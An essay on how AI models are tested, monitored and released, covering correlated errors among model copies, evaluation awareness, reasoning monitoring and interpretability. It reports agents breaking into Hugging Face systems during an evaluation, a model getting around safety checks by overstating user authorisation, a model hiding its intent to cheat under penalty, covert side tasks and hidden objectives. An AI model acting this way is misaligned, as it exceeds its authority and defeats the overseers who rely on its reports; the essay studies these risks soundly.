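If a thousand people judge the same case, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten of them will. The number will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If a thousand identical copies of a model judge the case, there is a 99% chance that all of them are right and a 1% chance that all of them are wrong. The average number of errors is ten either way, but the spread is very different. For *n* deciders with error rate *p*:

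variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between any two deciders' errors, which is 0 for independent people and 1 for identical copies. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3 errors for the people and about 100 for the copies. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 errors to 32.

This matters most when one decision-maker is supposed to check another. If two radiologists each miss 1% of tumours independently, both will miss the same tumour one time in 10,000. If a program misses 1% of tumours, a second copy will miss the same ones, so the rate stays at one in 100. A rival company's program may help less than a hospital would hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong,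 they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions. With four options per question, they would agree by chance a third of the time.

Real copies are less alike than the example assumes, because their output is partly random and they receive different instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents didn't all act alike, but they were exchanging messages, so they weren't acting independently. Human employees can also persuade one another to do things, but this rarely spreads to hundreds of people within a few days.

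People's errors are correlated too. A woman with breast cancer who asked for a second opinion in 1920 would probably have met another surgeon who believed Halsted. Copies can also share a flaw when the system isn't opaque. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw in software that programmers had written by hand. The risk from copies is a good reason to test a widely used system more thoroughly and introduce it gradually. It is a weaker reason to demand a mechanistic explanation, though one might reveal a shared fault before all the copies encounter the case that triggers it.

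### People also behave better when watched

In 2014, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic dispensers at a Canadian hospital and found that staff cleaned their hands about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. In a 2017 study, Michael Barnett and colleagues found that patients were slightly less likely to die within 30 days if they entered an American hospital during the week of an unannounced inspection (7.03% against 7.21%). Like Fable 5.2 in peralice's test, the hospital staff behaved much better when watched, so being able to act differently under observation doesn't make AI different in kind from people, though it does distinguish both from a drug.

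Employees may also act differently when they are being checked, and employers manage this risk without studying their brains. They carry out surprise audits, limit how much money one person can approve, and require a second signature for large payments. American bank regulators encourage banks to make staff take two weeks' leave in a row, because many frauds need somebody's daily attention to stay hidden.

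Developers can do much the same with AI, and in some respects more thoroughly. They can record everything a model writes, restrict which files and websites it can reach, and turn it off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the testing report published with the model, describes problems found by monitoring inside the company. In rare cases the model worked around a safety check, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and all seemed to be attempts to finish the user's task.

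But some methods that work on people work poorly on AI models. A second signature adds little if the second signer is a copy of the first. A bank clerk who steals risks prison, but a model has no obvious equivalent punishment to fear. We also have centuries of experience with what tempts clerks, which relates to Hill's point about familiarity.

Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, a form of monitoring that has no human counterpart. METR praises OpenAI for not penalising its models during training for what they write in this reasoning. An experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025 shows the risk of such penalties. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

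A model's written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring even if developers don't interfere with it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what their reasoning contains and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### A failed test is easier to believe

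Behavioural tests can still stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing what in the network caused the fault, just as Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market without knowing what it did to an embryo.

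If models mostly behave better when they suspect a test, tests are a sound basis for rejecting a model but a weaker one for approving it. A model that misbehaves when it may suspect a test will probably misbehave at least as often when it doesn't. This reasoning fails if a model does something harmful because it thinks nothing in the test is real. To guard against this, Anthropic asks Claude in its written principles to act as if the consequences may be real, whether or not it suspects a test. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

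The quality of the test also matters. In November, Anthropic published advice on designing safety evaluations, and Caroline Ryan summarises it in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that minor choices, such as how a tester arranges the answer options, can change the result.

### Can looking inside fill the gap?

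If a model might hide a fault from its testers, researchers can try to find the fault by looking inside the model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that this will work. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare large networks with the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they think an explanation short enough to understand would leave too much out. It would especially lose the exceptions, which are often where dangerous behaviour arises.

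They also think the field has a poor record. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network produced almost the same pictures after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of texts. A Google DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of a model called Chinchilla that performed one task, but those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

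The argument about exceptions is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify that a model has no hidden faults, though less so for an assessor looking for a particular one. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, rather than relying on outward behaviour alone. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that accompany something like honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns. An assessor who took their advice would still look inside the model, but wouldn't try to explain it part by part.

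An experiment from March 2025 suggests that access to a model's internals and training data helps people discover its hidden objectives. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams try to discover it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Because the successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals, the result doesn't show how much interpretability helped.

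Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 list of failures also couldn't include Anthropic's scores for evaluation awareness. These scores measure a state that the model often doesn't mention, and they are hard to verify because nobody has an independent record of what the model was responding to. An intervention offers a partial check. According to AllThings.How, when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.7, the model became more deceptive, by a larger margin than earlier models had. This would be surprising if the patterns had nothing to do with how the model behaved in tests, unless suppressing any pattern of that size makes a model more deceptive.

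### What internal analysis has done for releases

Amodei hopes that a scan of a model's internals will become a key part of deciding whether to release it. So far, his company, Anthropic, has used such analysis mainly to check whether it can trust its behavioural tests. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had experimented with interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, as practical tools for investigating the model. By September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 placed its section on the model's internals under a heading about the reliability of the assessment.

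Outward behaviour has had a more visible influence on Anthropic's conclusions. With Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate at "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its case for the model's safety chiefly on record scores in the automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios and is, according to Anthropic, its most comprehensive alignment test. Outside organisations, including METR, also tested the model.

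For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists interpretability as one of four sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Anthropic released the model despite its higher awareness score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each category of risk and then decides by feel. He thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

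Anthropic could rely less on intuition in its decision by repeating the Opus 4.7 experiment on Mythos 5.2. It would suppress the patterns associated with tests, suppress unrelated patterns of the same size for comparison, and publish how much more often the model misbehaved in each case. If suppressing awareness made little difference, the behavioural audit's good results would be more trustworthy than a score of 43% suggests. If misbehaviour rose sharply, Anthropic would have a reason to delay release that it had not found in its outward tests.
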